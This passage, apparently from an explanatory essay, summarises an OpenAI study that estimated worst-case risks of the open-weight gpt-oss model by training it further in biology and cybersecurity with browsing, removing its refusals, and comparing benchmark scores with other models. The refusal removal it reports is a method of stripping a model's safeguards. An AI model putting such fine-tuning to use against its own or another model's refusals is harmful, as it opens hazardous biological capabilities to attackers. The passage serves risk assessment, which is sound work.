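The closest thing to a real test of relearning comes from OpenAI. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to find out, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make it. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. The researchers then gave the model further reward training in biology, with a web browser available, and removed its refusals.

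The resulting model scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and beat it by one point on the other. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open model, with browsing. It was generally the most capable open model tested, but the others had no equivalent training, so their scores understate what an attacker could do with them. It remained below the human expert baseline at debugging laboratory protocols, even after extra training aimed at that skill.

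Wallace and colleagues also looked for an effect of halving the biology data. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, so the reduction had little visible effect.

Removing a random half of a dataset is very different from removing a subject, because the model still sees most facts, only less often. If ten documents mention a fact, the chance that all ten are removed is about one in 1,000. By contrast, the strong filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested removed every document it flagged.

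The study by Wallace and colleagues can't show whether rewards or browsing restored filtered knowledge. Gpt-oss probably still had much of the subject knowledge, so part of any improvement could be better recall. It also had a browser during the biology tests, so it could look up facts it had never learned. Removing the refusals raised scores without teaching the model anything, and on one test the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals.

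The team had no thoroughly filtered model to train in the same way. To isolate relearning, they would have needed to remove such a model's refusals before the first measurement, train it with browsing, and then test it offline. They mention that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and that further pretraining on the filtered documents, which they did not try, might achieve more than further reward training.

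The study also included cybersecurity training, but the pretraining filter targeted biological and similar weapons, so the model had not been filtered for security knowledge. Reward training on security puzzles, again with browsing, produced at most a slight improvement, and the model still performed below o3. It didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too early, not from gaps in its knowledge of security.
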